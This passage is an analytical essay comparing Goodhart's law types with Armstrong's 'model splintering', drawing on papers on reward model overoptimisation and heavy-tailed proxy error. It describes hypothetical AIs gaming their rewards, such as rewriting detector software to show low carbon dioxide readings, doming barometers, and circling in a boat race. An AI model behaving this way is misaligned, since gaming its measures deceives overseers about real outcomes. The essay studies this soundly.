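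Neth calls this proxy failure and doesn't use the four Goodhart types, but it resembles the disc if one thinks of the optimiser as choosing among feasible states. Neth's basic model has no uncertainty. Nobody learns anything, no features appear or disappear, and the words "happiness" and "beauty" stay equally clear throughout. The proxy fails because it omits something that competes for the same resources. Neth takes a general version of this from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), who showed that if increasing any feature uses more of the shared resources, and the proxy always increases with the features it includes, then maximising the proxy eventually pushes every omitted feature to its minimum.

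### Is a reward an instruction or a clue?

The AI in the disc example is instructed to maximise U, which makes U a fixed specification. People can also treat a reward as evidence about V. The reward then shows the AI what people wanted in the cases they had in mind, but leaves open what they would want elsewhere.

If the reward is a specification, extremal Goodhart hardly ever involves splintering in the formal sense. As long as the refined model still contains U, the obvious successor to "maximise U" is "maximise U". The reward stays perfectly clear, but it carries over to the new model too easily, and people dislike the result. On AXRP, Armstrong discussed this kind of failure in connection with Nate Soares's "left turn", the idea that at some point an AI's capabilities will generalise much more easily than its goals. Armstrong thinks of a gain in capability as an improvement in the AI's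 world model, and he expects things to go "hideously wrong" if the model improves while the goal keeps its original naive definition.

If the reward is evidence, the verdicts are more varied.

| Case | Reward as a specification | Reward as evidence about V |
|---|---|---|
| Model insufficiency (the line and the curve) | No splintering | Splintering, since both fit the records |
| Change in regime, with no feature marking the break | No splintering | No splintering, since only the wrong rule looks natural |
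| Change in regime, with a feature marking the break | No splintering | Splintering, if the records don't settle which rule is right |
| The disc, when the AI knows about the circle | No splintering | No splintering, and no failure either |

The disc differs from the other cases because treating U as evidence about V removes the failure. An AI that did this and knew about the circle would see that the average V is highest when U is a little under 3.7, so it would choose a point there and ignore the higher values of U. If it didn't know about the circle, it would be in much the same position as the AI that didn't know about the fungus.

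Armstrong mostly prefers the evidence reading. He describes wireheading as partly the mistake of treating the reward signal as the actual reward when it was only information about the reward. Similarly, an AI playing a boat-racing game can discover by exploring that going round in circles earns the most points, but it needs more than exploration to work out that this isn't a desirable extension of the original goal. Armstrong uses "empirical generalisation" to mean the ability to keep one's concepts useful for influencing the world across such changes, and he doesn't expect it to produce value generalisation by itself.

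Armstrong's 2020 position was between the two readings. He compared his approach with active inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI asks people about a reward function it doesn't know, but he preferred to think of the reward as known and the features as uncertain. For example, the AI knows that it should count red objects but has to find out what "red" should refer to when red objects come in new varieties. This fits the rubes and bleggs well but not the disc, because U and V are both clear features that leave the AI nothing to be uncertain about.

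"Splintering" has also covered two things from the beginning. In his informal explanation of 2020, Armstrong says that model splintering happens when a move to a new model leaves an idea "undermined or underdefined". The farmer's reward is underdefined because the line and the curve give it two plausible meanings. In the carbon dioxide example, an AI that understands photosynthesis and kills the plants anyway has a reward that is undermined, at least from the designers' point of view, but not underdefined. Armstrong's formal definition covers only the underdefined case, because it tests whether natural refactorings disagree or don't exist. The claim that extremal Goodhart is a kind of splintering is therefore much more plausible on the informal definition than on the formal one.

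This may also explain why the claim seems right to so many people who think about examples. Designers usually intend a reward as evidence of what they want, but then build a system that treats it as a specification. When the system reaches an extreme state, the designers can see two ways to extend the reward to that state, the literal one and the one they would have chosen if they had thought of it. The reward has splintered for the designers but not for the system, which follows only the literal version.

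### Splintering without optimisation

The converse question is whether a reward can splinter without an extremal failure. Garrabrant addressed a version of this in the discussion of his 2017 post, where the example was sugar. Human ancestors had little sugar, and a taste for it correlated with nutrition and survival. Modern humans seek out sugar, eat far too much of it, and become less healthy.

One commenter didn't think extremal Goodhart should count as Goodhart's law, because he saw going beyond the range of one's data as a different mistake. He wanted to keep the term "Goodhart's law" for cases like artificial sweeteners, which break the link between sweetness and calories while one of the two stays in its familiar range. Garrabrant replied that he doesn't count every mismatch between training data and environment either. He counts a mismatch if optimising for the proxy has made it large,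 and the environment differs from the training data because the proxy is large, since the optimisation has then caused the proxy to fail.

Each half of this condition rules out some cases. Suppose a new disease makes even small amounts of sugar dangerous. A taste for sugar is now a bad guide to health, but not because there is a lot of sugar, so the first half isn't met. Or suppose a ship sinks and its cargo of sugar dissolves into an island's only lake. The islanders take in far more sugar than before, and the amount harms them, but the second half isn't met because nobody was trying to get more.

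Reward splintering has no such condition. In CoinRun, a video game used to train AI agents, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, and researchers then moved it. "Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" agreed in every training level but disagree in the new ones. Both are natural refactorings of the training reward, so the reward has splintered. However badly the agent does, this isn't extremal Goodhart by Garrabrant's condition, because the researchers moved the coin and the agent's pursuit of a high score played no part in the change.

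Extremal Goodhart and reward splintering are harder to separate when an AI changes its own environment. The reward of Armstrong's toy AI splintered when it learned to change the captions on photographs. If it gained that ability by accident, the splintering came before any Goodhart effect. If it sought new abilities because they would raise its score, optimisation helped to cause the splintering. (Changing a caption is an intervention, so any Goodhart effect that followed would probably be causal.) The more an AI can reshape its surroundings, the more often we would expect its optimisation to be the cause when it moves outside its old model. Armstrong's claim that AIs search the odd corners of their goals is most convincing for AIs of this kind. It doesn't make the two failures identical, but it would explain why they so often occur together.

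Garrabrant's condition depends on how a state came about. Suppose two AIs are in the same situation with the same reward, one because it optimised its way there and the other because a tester put it there. Only the first is an example of Goodhart's law. This difference may not matter for working out what the reward should mean now, but it matters for deciding whether less optimisation would have prevented the problem, since optimising less would not have helped the second AI.

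### Targets that people haven't settled

CoinRun and the sugary lake both have a definite V. People wanted the agent to get the coin, and the islanders wanted to be healthy. Splintering differs most from extremal Goodhart when V itself is unclear.

Armstrong's slides illustrate "strong underdefined preferences" with a Croatian, communist, Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. This person could be loyal to the party, to the federation and to other Croats without ever having to rank them. Then Yugoslavia broke up, and the loyalties conflicted. These preferences may have been strong enough to die for, but it doesn't follow that the person's mind already contained a ranking of them.

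The slides also list "Honour is vital" and "Happiness is important" in an outline of past, present and future morality. Honour once combined a good reputation, personal integrity and a readiness to fight over insults, among other things. Someone who sincerely wanted to protect honour in 1750 might have had no view about what to protect once these stopped occurring together. Social change separated them, without any optimiser aiming at a measure of honour.

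Manheim and Garrabrant's framework has trouble with cases like this because it assigns a number V(s) to every state. The regulator may not know V(s), but it exists, so one can ask whether U still tracks it. Where V is undefined, U can't be too high or too low relative to it, and the two have no relationship that could collapse.

Armstrong tries not to depend on whether V already exists and people just haven't discovered it. In 2020 he argued that moral realists hope to discover a complete system of morality and non-realists hope to construct one, but both should agree that nobody has one in a form an AI could use. He went further in 2026, arguing that an AI with unlimited computation and observations could work out how to update its descriptive concepts, but that extending values involves moral choices that observations don't settle. Scientists could refine the concept of heat and discard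 vitalism, the idea that living things contain a special life force, but people who want to prevent suffering have to decide how to extend the concept of suffering when it becomes awkward, rather than discard it.

Neth's paper examines how much of a target must exist before one can say a proxy has failed. It considers three conditions under which maximising a proxy goes wrong, each of which places a different requirement on V.

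Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a condition called Compactness. Roughly, for any level of V, the states within the budget that reach at least that level must form a closed and bounded region, so that nobody can keep making trade-offs forever without exceeding the budget or falling below that level. This requires V to be a numerical scale, though multiplying it by a positive number or adding a constant changes nothing, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Neth thinks Compactness is the wrong condition. It excludes any V with a limit to how bad things can get, yet proxies can fail in worlds with such a limit. It is also too weak, since a world can satisfy it and still improve under proxy optimisation, like the world that began with 2 units each of happiness and beauty.

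Neth's preferred conditions require less of V. Actual Balance holds if the present world has more than the minimum of some feature that the proxy omits, and every feasible state with the minimum of that feature is worse than the present. V only has to rank states as better or worse for this condition, and it can leave some pairs of states unranked. Minimal Balance holds if every best feasible state has more than the minimum of some omitted feature. Here V only has to pick out which feasible states are best, without ranking the others.

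Under these conditions, much of Goodhart's law still applies to unsettled targets. In Armstrong's example of happiness, suppose an AI maximises the number of smiling faces and fills the world with statues. Even a ranking with large gaps puts this below the present world, so the proxy has failed. The failure is extremal if the AI got there by selecting for more and more faces. Now suppose the AI fills the world with contented minds that have no continuity of experience. The ranking has a gap there, because people haven't decided whether such minds count as happy. We can say that the reward for happiness has splintered, but not that U has stopped tracking V.

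Armstrong makes a similar point about human feedback. There may be no single best way to define the uncoerced opinion of a well-informed person, but there are many terrible ways to get one, and some ways are clearly better than others. So even when V is not fully settled, it is often settled enough for the worst outcomes to count as bad, and an AI with a powerful optimiser may well produce such outcomes.

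This doesn't show that a target exists independently of its proxies. Neth assumes, at least to begin with, that there is a correct way to make trade-offs, and asks what follows for proxies. The paper does mention one complication, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value capture, in which a simplified metric distorts the values of the people who use it. If a university counts publications for long enough, its researchers may come to care about the count itself. The count is then a very poor proxy for what they originally wanted but a fairly good one for what they want now. One has to choose which of these is V before applying Goodhart's law, and the researchers' own preferences may not help, since the metric has been changing them.

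People can also fill a gap in V later. If they eventually decide that contented minds without continuity of experience aren't happy, they might call the AI's decision to produce them a case of extremal Goodhart. But when the AI made that decision, there was not yet a fact about whether such minds were happy, so the AI couldn't have been wrong about it.

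## Regressional Goodhart: error inside an unchanged model

In regressional Goodhart, a high proxy value is partly luck. The simplest model of this is

U = V + X

where X is an error that has nothing to do with V. Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed, both with mean 0. If someone sees a proxy value of u, what target value should they expect?

The target could have any value v, in which case the error was u − v. The probability density of that combination is proportional to

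exp(−v² / 2var(V) − (u − v)² / 2var(X))

This is highest where v / var(V) = (u − v) / var(X). Given u, V is still normally distributed, so its most likely value is also its average. Solving for v gives

E[V | U = u] = u × var(V) / (var(V) + var(X))

The expected target is the proxy value, shrunk by the share of the variation that comes from V. With equal variances this share is one half, so a proxy value of 4 predicts a target of 2. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a version for means other than 0, in which the prediction shrinks towards the average V:

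E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[V] − E[X]) × var(V) / (var(V) + var(X))

In the carbon dioxide example, suppose the AI's plans cut the concentration by 5 parts per million (ppm) on average, with a standard deviation of 2 ppm. Over this range a bigger cut means a better climate, so the actual cut can stand in for V. The detectors' error has a standard deviation of 1 ppm. The variances are 4 and 1, so the factor is 0.8. If the best-looking plan has a measured cut of 10 ppm, the AI should expect an actual cut of 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 9 ppm. If the detectors' error instead had a standard deviation of 4 ppm, the factor would be 0.2, and the AI should expect an actual cut of only 6 ppm from the same reading.

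### Why the reward doesn't splinter

The AI's world model here includes the detector reading and the actual concentration as features, and Q describes how they vary together. Selecting the plan with the lowest reading doesn't change the features or Q. It doesn't add environments to E either, because a normal distribution has no upper limit, so E already included very lucky plans. The AI can calculate the shrinkage from Q before it tries anything. The reward can't splinter because the model isn't refined.

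The best counter-argument is that noise usually has a cause. Suppose the detectors read low in humid air. A refined model can include humidity, and someone who used to think only of "the carbon dioxide level" now has two features, the reading and the concentration. This counts as a refinement, and Armstrong said on AXRP that the formalism can capture even the smallest changes. The old reward could now refer to either feature, which looks like splintering.

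Whether the reward splinters depends on the tolerance in "approximately equal", since a disagreement between two candidates counts only if both match the old reward. Suppose matching means being within 1 ppm of the old reward on average. Two matching candidates then can't be more than 2 ppm apart on average in the old environments. If humidity varies just as the old noise did, the new model adds no environments where they could move further apart. So when the errors are small, both candidates match and roughly agree with each other, and when the errors are large, at least one fails to match and isn't a refactoring. For errors of intermediate size, the reward could splinter, but only if the tolerance for disagreement is less than twice the tolerance for matching.

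An average over all plans hides the larger errors among the plans a powerful optimiser picks. In the example with the better detectors, the reading and the concentration differ by about 0.8 ppm on average, but the expected gap is 2 ppm among plans with a measured cut of 15 ppm, which only about one plan in 260,000 reaches. A tolerance of 1.5 ppm would therefore hold for the plans as a whole but fail for the ones the optimiser picks. Saying that the reward has splintered for those plans would mean measuring disagreement over the optimiser's choices, which Armstrong's definition doesn't do.

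The counter-argument works better if humidity starts to vary more than it used to. Suppose the AI considers plans for the tropics, where the air is so damp that the detectors are off by 20 ppm. The two candidates now disagree badly in environments that the old model didn't cover, so the reward splinters, but this is no longer regressional Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss proxies with an additional cause that the regulator has ignored. If that cause has the same distribution as the error the regulator assumed, it only makes the regressional effect worse. If its distribution is different, the result is model insufficiency, and if its effect is nonlinear, the result can be a change in regime. Both are forms of extremal Goodhart.

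### Is it Goodhart's law at all?

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that regressional Goodhart doesn't fit the usual statements of the law. A seven-foot basketball player is better on average than a six-foot one, even if the tallest player isn't the best. Height was an imperfect measure before anyone selected on it, and it is no worse a measure among the tall, so the relationship hasn't collapsed. The law would cover regressional Goodhart if it were broadened to say that optimising V through an imperfect proxy often fails. The post prefers a narrower version, which requires the failure to go beyond the error that an imperfect correlation makes inevitable.

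Manheim replied that his paper with Garrabrant makes a clearer connection to "tails come apart", meaning that the cases with the highest U are usually not the ones with the highest V. He also pointed to a later, partly finished series of posts that might clarify how regressional and extremal Goodhart differ. His reply doesn't really answer the objection, since the objector already accepted that this happens and was asking whether it deserved the name.

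Part of the disagreement is about which statistical relation has to collapse. The post mentions that a correlation usually gets weaker when one looks only at high values of U, but sets this aside. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, make the correlation at high proxy values their main measure. For normal V and X, they prove that the correlation among the top fraction α of proxy values goes to 0 as α does, but extremely slowly. In the detector example it is 0.89 over all plans, about 0.53 in the top 1 per cent, and still about 0.35 in the top millionth. The expected target keeps rising along the same straight line, so that relation does not collapse.

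For someone choosing a plan, the line matters more, so the objection seems right about normal error. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimisation" for the stronger failure, in which raising the proxy lowers the target. Normal, independent error never causes this failure, though other kinds of error can.

### When the error has a heavy tail

Garrabrant called regressional Goodhart by far the most benign of the four types, though also the hardest to avoid. That is true of normal error, but the normal distribution makes extreme values unusually rare. An error has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that

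e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ for every t > 0

Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa explain why this matters in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023). When V and X are normally distributed, each extra unit of either is harder to get than the last, so a very high U most likely comes from a moderately high V and a moderately high X. When the tails are heavy, it most likely comes from one of them being enormous while the other stays ordinary. If X has the heavier tail, X will almost always be the enormous one.

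The table compares two kinds of error, both with mean 0 and variance 1. V is normal with variance 1 in both cases. The heavy-tailed error has the density (2/π) / (1 + x²)², which is a rescaled Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Proxy value U | Expected V, normal error | Expected V, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.34 |
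| 6 | 3 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.20 |

Up to a proxy value of about 3, the heavy-tailed proxy is the better guide. Beyond that, a higher value of this proxy predicts a lower target, and at 20 almost all of the gain is gone. The shrinkage formula uses only the variances, so it gives the same answer for both columns, and that answer is badly wrong for the heavy-tailed error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both columns. Their Theorem 5 is about heavy tails. It assumes that

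- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean;
- X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed: P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) → 2 for two independent draws of X;
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X: tᵖ × P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0 for some p > 1.

Then E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞, so in the limit, selecting on the proxy does not raise the expected value of V. By contrast, their Theorem 6 shows that E[V | U > t] → ∞ if V and X are independent, V has a finite mean and no upper limit, and P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0. Normally distributed error satisfies the last condition.

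Exponential error falls between the cases the two theorems cover. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study it for a target spread evenly between 0 and 1, and find that the expected target rises to a plateau, after which further selection neither helps nor hurts. With power-law error (a density proportional to x^(−β), with β > 3), the expected target rises and then falls back to its unselected average, and the correlation between proxy and target becomes negative among the top values. An option with a low V needs a bigger error to pass a high threshold than one with a high V, and under a power law, options that need bigger errors tend to overshoot the threshold by more. So the options with the highest proxy values tend to be those with the lowest V.

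If V and X both follow power laws, the one with the heavier tail dominates at the extremes. When that is V, the correlation approaches 1 and the proxy is excellent there. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rule of thumb for how far one can safely select, which, at a correlation of 0.99 between proxy and target, suggests keeping at least the top 14 per cent. The rule isn't general. In their own example with two power laws, it would put the limit at about one option in 256, but the harm only begins at around one in four million.

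"Catastrophic" is also a relative term here. If V and X are independent, selecting options above a threshold can't lower the expected target below the unselected average, however heavy the tail, because an option with a higher V needs less luck to pass. At worst, the effort of selecting is wasted, which supports a weak version of Garrabrant's claim.

### When the error depends on the target

That guarantee can fail when the error depends on V. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean 0 and the same variance at every value of V, but a heavier tail where V is worse. As selection on the proxy gets stronger, it increasingly favors the worst options, and the expected target goes to minus infinity. Checking the error's mean and variance at each value of V would not reveal the problem.

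This failure doesn't require heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues let V be normal with variance 1, and add normal error with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1 and no error otherwise. The highest proxy values then come almost entirely from mediocre options with large errors. The paper gives the limit of the expected target as 0. It should be 1, since mediocre options with V near 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high proxy value. Either way, V stops improving even though the proxy is unbiased and the error is light-tailed at every V.

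Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence more systematically. They first let V and X be jointly normal with covariance c, and show that for a high threshold m

E[V | U > m] ≈ m × (var(V) + c) / (var(V) + var(X) + 2c)

With c = 0 this is the shrinkage factor again. They assume that V has a larger variance than X, which guarantees that the factor is positive, so the expected target rises without limit as selection gets harder. They call this "benign" Goodhart because the target rises even though the correlation within the selected group still goes to 0. Without their assumption, the factor can be negative. If var(V) = 1, var(X) = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, and harder selection makes the expected target steadily worse, even though all the distributions are normal.

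Majka and El-Mhamdi's ICML workshop paper also gives an example in which the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be larger when V is small. V follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 and a minimum of 0. As selection gets stronger, the expected value of V falls to 0, whereas a random choice would give 1 on average. It falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, which is the opposite of what the independent case would suggest. A lighter tail makes huge errors rarer among good options, so a huge error is stronger evidence of a bad option.

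Evidence from real systems suggests that dependence may matter more than heavy tails. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models (programs that predict how highly people would rate an AI's output) using a fixed "gold" model in place of human raters. They point out that if simple regressional Goodhart were the only effect, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score. The gold score instead rose and then fell, so either the noise broke the simple assumptions or another type of Goodhart was involved.

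Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random text, and the larger one to score 16,000 sequences that a chatbot had written. Most of the distributions looked close to normal, and one was ambiguous. If errors in such models are light-tailed and independent of V, the fall that Gao and colleagues observed shouldn't happen, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on V. They add that the models in the earlier study may instead have had heavier tails. Tests on two small models can't show which explanation is right, and a light-tailed reward is only indirect evidence of a light-tailed error.

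### Rare errors and new regimes

In the heavy-tailed column of the table, the average V rises with U, peaks and then falls, as it does in Garrabrant's disc. Nobody could tell from the curve alone which type of Goodhart caused it.

A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* thought that independent noise was the wrong model for most of the cases people worry about, because a proxy usually fails by behaving differently in a different domain. An expert, for example, judges proposals well until one contains superhumanly clever manipulation. The reviewer didn't expect this to behave like noise at all, and it seems much closer to extremal Goodhart.

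Some cases fit either description. Suppose the whole detector network breaks down during one plan in 10,000 and overstates the cut by 100 ppm. An AI choosing among a million plans will come across about a hundred breakdowns, and the plans with breakdowns will take all the top places in its ranking. One can describe this as a single distribution of errors with a few enormous values, or as two regimes, working detectors and broken ones. The second description needs a feature that marks the breakdowns, and the AI may not have one.

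Measuring the same plan again with new detectors can separate the two. If the first reading was a fluke, the second will probably be ordinary. In the extremal variant, where the plants died, every new detector would give the same correct, very low reading.

Whether the rare errors splinter the reward depends on whether the old model included them. If E already contained breakdowns and Q gave them the right probability, the AI can calculate that an extreme reading is probably a breakdown, and no reward splinters. But someone who had seen only a few hundred plans would probably have left breakdowns out. Adding them later introduces environments where the reading and the concentration differ by 100 ppm, so the reward splinters and the failure now looks extremal too. For errors this rare, whether the failure counts as only regressional or also extremal depends partly on how much data people had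 when they built the old model.

### Better estimates instead of better definitions

When the error is normal and independent, Garrabrant advises choosing the option with the highest proxy value. That value is an overestimate, but the option is still the best choice. A proxy that correlates more closely with the target will do better.

Shrinking the estimate shows how much to expect from a choice, and it can also change the choice if some options have noisier measurements than others. Suppose one plan has a measured cut of 10 ppm from the bad detectors, and another has 9 ppm from the good ones. After shrinking, the expected cuts are 6 ppm and 8.2 ppm, so the AI should take the second plan even though its measured cut is smaller. With heavy-tailed error, the AI should likewise take the option with the highest expected target, which in the table means a proxy value near 3. This requires knowing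 the error distribution, and the tail is the hardest part to learn because small samples rarely include extreme errors.

A second proxy with an independent error can help in two ways. The AI can pick a plan with the first proxy and estimate its value with the second, much as people in machine learning test a model on data they set aside. The selection doesn't bias the second estimate, because its errors played no part in the choice. Or the AI can average the two proxies before choosing. With two sets of good detectors, this halves the error variance and raises the shrinkage factor from 0.8 to 0.89.

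One can also try to remove the heavy tail, for instance by capping the reward, but Kwa and colleagues warn that this can create a new error. Financial returns really are heavy-tailed, so a trading AI with a capped reward would be penalized equally for a large loss and a ruinous one.

Asking what the reward means doesn't solve these problems. If the AI asked its designers whether "low carbon dioxide" refers to the readings or to the air, they would say the air. With normal error, the AI would then pick the same plan as before, because the plan with the lowest reading also has the lowest expected concentration. With heavy-tailed error, an AI that had been optimising the readings would at least learn to stop, but it still wouldn't know which plan to choose, because the designers don't know how far off the detectors are either.

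## Causal Goodhart: seeing a low reading and setting one

In causal Goodhart, the proxy works at first. The carbon dioxide detectors can be nearly perfect as long as only the air affects them, yet become useless once the AI starts setting the readings itself.

Suppose the air on any day is either low or high in carbon dioxide, and the reading nearly always matches the actual level. The table gives the probability of each combination.

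| | Air low | Air high |
|---|---|---|
| Reading low | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Reading high | 0.01 | 0.49 |

Someone who sees a low reading can be confident about the air:

P(air low | reading low) = 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.01) = 0.98

Now suppose the AI rewrites the detector's software so that it always shows a low reading. The software doesn't affect the air, so the air is low as often as it was before:

P(air low | do(reading low)) = P(air low) = 0.50

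The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and means that someone set the value instead of observing it.

The low reading is ordinary, since half of all readings were low before the AI touched the detector. Only its combination with high carbon dioxide is unusual, and that combination used to occur on one day in 100 and now occurs on one in two. A check for extreme proxy values would miss this, but a penalty on unusual combinations might catch it.

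Garrabrant's 2017 post gives the example of someone who stops going to the doctor to avoid hearing bad news, because people who haven't heard bad news from a doctor are usually healthier than people who have. His test for telling causal Goodhart from the other three types is whether the failure disappears when one samples a case with a high proxy value instead of causing one. Majka and El-Mhamdi represent optimisation as conditioning on a high proxy value, so their results cover sampling but not causing. In the table, conditioning on a low reading gives 0.98, and no further conditioning on the reading will give 0.50.

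### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three cases of causal Goodhart by which variable the regulator sets. A reward doesn't splinter in all of them.

In the shared-cause case, the regulator sets something that affects both the proxy and the target. Their example is two tests on which students' scores are correlated. A teacher trains general test-taking skills, and afterwards a score on one test predicts less about the other, because the remaining differences between students come from other factors. To put made-up numbers on this, let X be a student's skill and let the two scores be

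U = X + e₁ and V = X + e₂

where X has variance 1 and the errors are independent, with variance 0.25 each. The correlation between U and V is 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. If the average skill is 0 and training brings every student to exactly X = 1, the correlation falls to 0. Both average scores rise by one point, so the students may well be better off. But anyone who now picks students by U is picking them by luck.

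None of these states is unusual, since there were always students with a skill of 1 and scores like these. The reward doesn't splinter either. The difference between the scores is e₁ − e₂, which doesn't contain X, so a reward for U and a reward for V disagree exactly as much after the training as before it. Armstrong's definition asks how far apart two rewards are, whereas a Goodhart effect depends on whether they vary together. Fixing X leaves the distance unchanged and destroys the correlation. (Manheim and Garrabrant have the regulator set X to a maximal value, which could add an extremal failure if no student had ever been that skilled.)

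In the intermediary case, the regulator sets a variable on the causal path from the target to the proxy. For example, the atmosphere affects the air in a detector's inlet, which affects the reading. A filter changes the air in the inlet, so the reading no longer depends on the atmosphere. (If the causal diagram omits the inlet, the same filter counts as metric manipulation.) Whether the reward splinters depends on the model's features. A model with only the inlet air and the reading contains no ambiguity, because the detector still measures the inlet air correctly. If the model also includes the atmosphere, the old reward could refer to the air on either side of the filter, so it splinters.

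In metric manipulation, the regulator sets the proxy directly, as when a teacher changes students' grades. A reward splinters here if the AI's model includes both the proxy and what it measures, and covers cases where someone has set the proxy. "Keep the readings low" and "keep air pollution low" disagreed on 2 days in 100 before the AI rewrote the software, and on 50 in 100 afterwards. An AI that models only the readings has only one candidate reward, so it has no reason to hesitate.

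### Five real features and five detector features

Armstrong includes this condition in his treatment of wireheading. In his 2020 post, an AI sorts rubes and bleggs using detectors for five of their properties. Its model includes both the five properties and the five detector signals. These match perfectly in training, so the AI might wrongly learn to maximise the signals. When it refines its model to include environments where the signals and the properties differ, it finds that the training reward has splintered. Armstrong's slides describe this as the splintering of "Reward channel = desired behaviour". The AI can then ask people for more information or follow an automatic rule against wireheading.

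This check requires a boundary between features of the world and features of the detectors, and Armstrong has shown that the boundary isn't sharp. *Defining AI wireheading* discusses an AI that is supposed to raise atmospheric pressure, as measured by barometers. If the AI builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air, Armstrong counts this as wireheading, because the AI has taken control of a measurement channel much smaller than the atmosphere. A single dome around the whole planet wouldn't count. But the small domes could grow and merge until they covered the planet, and there is no particular size at which this would stop being wireheading. Anyone using the ten-feature method would have to decide whether the air next to a barometer belongs to the world or to the detector, and the answer seems to depend on the size of the dome.

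The method also helps only if the AI treats its training reward as evidence of what people wanted, and not as a fixed specification.

### An explanation or a new label?

Since Q has no notation for interventions, it can express the 0.98 in the detector example but not the 0.50.

The same Q is compatible with different answers, so this isn't just a gap in the notation. Suppose the table described a greenhouse where a dial controls the supply of carbon dioxide, with the dial's setting in place of the detector's reading. Seeing the dial at "low" would make low carbon dioxide 98 per cent likely, and so would turning it to "low". Armstrong wanted his format to cover causal graphs along with most other kinds of model. The format keeps what a causal graph predicts from observations but loses the direction of the arrows, which is the only difference between the detector and the dial.

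Causal Goodhart can still enter the formalism if one lists interventions among the environments. The refined model needs one more feature, which records whether the AI has set the reading. Then

Q*(air low | reading low, detector untouched) = 0.98

Q*(air low | reading low, AI set the reading) = 0.50

The map q sends the untouched environments to the old ones, so the new model agrees with the old one there. The environments where the AI set the reading lie outside E₀*, and the two candidate rewards differ there. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* notes that Armstrong dropped E from the triple in later posts. The same approach still works without E, because the new feature and Q* contain all the information.

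This mostly relabels the proxy's failure rather than explaining it. Nobody could have worked out the 0.50 from the old table, because the same line would have to be 0.98 for the greenhouse dial. Someone who already knows that the air causes the reading can record the correct number in the formalism.

The move is more useful for finding out what is wrong with the reward. The AI doesn't need the exact number to discover that the reward has splintered. It only needs to know that tampering can separate the reading from the air, which gives it a reason to ask which one people care about. The splintering account thus identifies a question the designers left unanswered. Manheim and Garrabrant's causal account predicts what happens when someone sets the reading, but it doesn't raise that question because it takes V as given.

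### Does anyone have to be mistaken?

Manheim and Garrabrant claim that causal Goodhart, unlike the regressional and extremal types, can occur without any uncertainty or misunderstanding of the relationships involved, because the regulator's action is enough to cause it. For example, someone might use a model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, then build so many that they slow the wind. Later in the paper, though, they trace causal Goodhart to mistaken or missing causal knowledge, or to a lack of foresight. Manheim (2018), in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, goes further and calls it "always a mistake of understanding".

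These claims are easier to reconcile if they are about different parties. An AI instructed to minimise the readings can understand the whole causal structure, know that filters do nothing for the atmosphere, and fit them anyway because that is the easiest way to get low readings. The AI isn't mistaken, but its designers were if they expected low readings to require clean air. A regulator who wants V and understands the system wouldn't fit the filters, but might knowingly destroy a correlation for other reasons, like a teacher who accepts a less informative test in order to have better-prepared students. So the paper's claim that nobody need be mistaken seems right, and Manheim's stronger statement holds only for people who wanted V and didn't foresee the result.

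This affects the splintering account because Armstrong's definition requires a change of model, and an AI that has always understood its detectors never has to revise its beliefs about them. Its reward can still splinter under Armstrong's account, which recommends checking a training reward against a model of the training environment. If nobody tampered with the detectors during training, the readings matched the air there, and the check will find both candidates however long the AI has known about filters. In this respect, causal Goodhart fits the splintering account better than Garrabrant's disc does, because U and V in the disc were never close enough to be interchangeable.

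### Selecting instead, or checking the causal path

Garrabrant's simplest remedy is to select instead of intervening. Someone who needs a site with little carbon dioxide in the air can compare existing sites and choose one with a low reading. The choice changes neither the air nor the detector, so the 98 per cent figure applies. The same goes for choosing an algorithm by its score on test data. But an AI whose job is to change the atmosphere can't choose among existing atmospheres. It has to choose among plans, and if it ranks them by their predicted readings, a plan to fit filters may rank first. Selection is only safe when the options arose without anyone aiming at the proxy.

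He also suggests checking that the proxy causes the target before acting on the proxy. The readings don't affect the air, so this check would lead the AI to act on emissions instead, which affect the air and, through it, the readings.

Manheim doubts that anyone can do this check reliably. He argues that even randomised trials don't reveal a causal structure properly unless they test every combination of factors, which would mean 1,024 combinations for ten yes-or-no factors. His example is a campaign to protect crops by killing the birds that eat them, which backfires because the birds also eat other pests. Telling an AI to minimise its impact wouldn't prevent this, because the AI would predict its impact from the same faulty causal model. He expects such mistakes to appear more often after deployment than in testing, since test environments are usually simple and well specified.

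A commenter proposed having the AI explain how each of its plans would affect the proxy. People could then reject a plan to raise scores on an online happiness questionnaire by hacking the questionnaire, even if they didn't understand how the hack worked. Manheim replied that people often don't understand the domain well enough to judge. That problem is serious in cases like the birds, but less serious for tampering, because the explanation would mention the detector.

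### Removing the incentive to tamper

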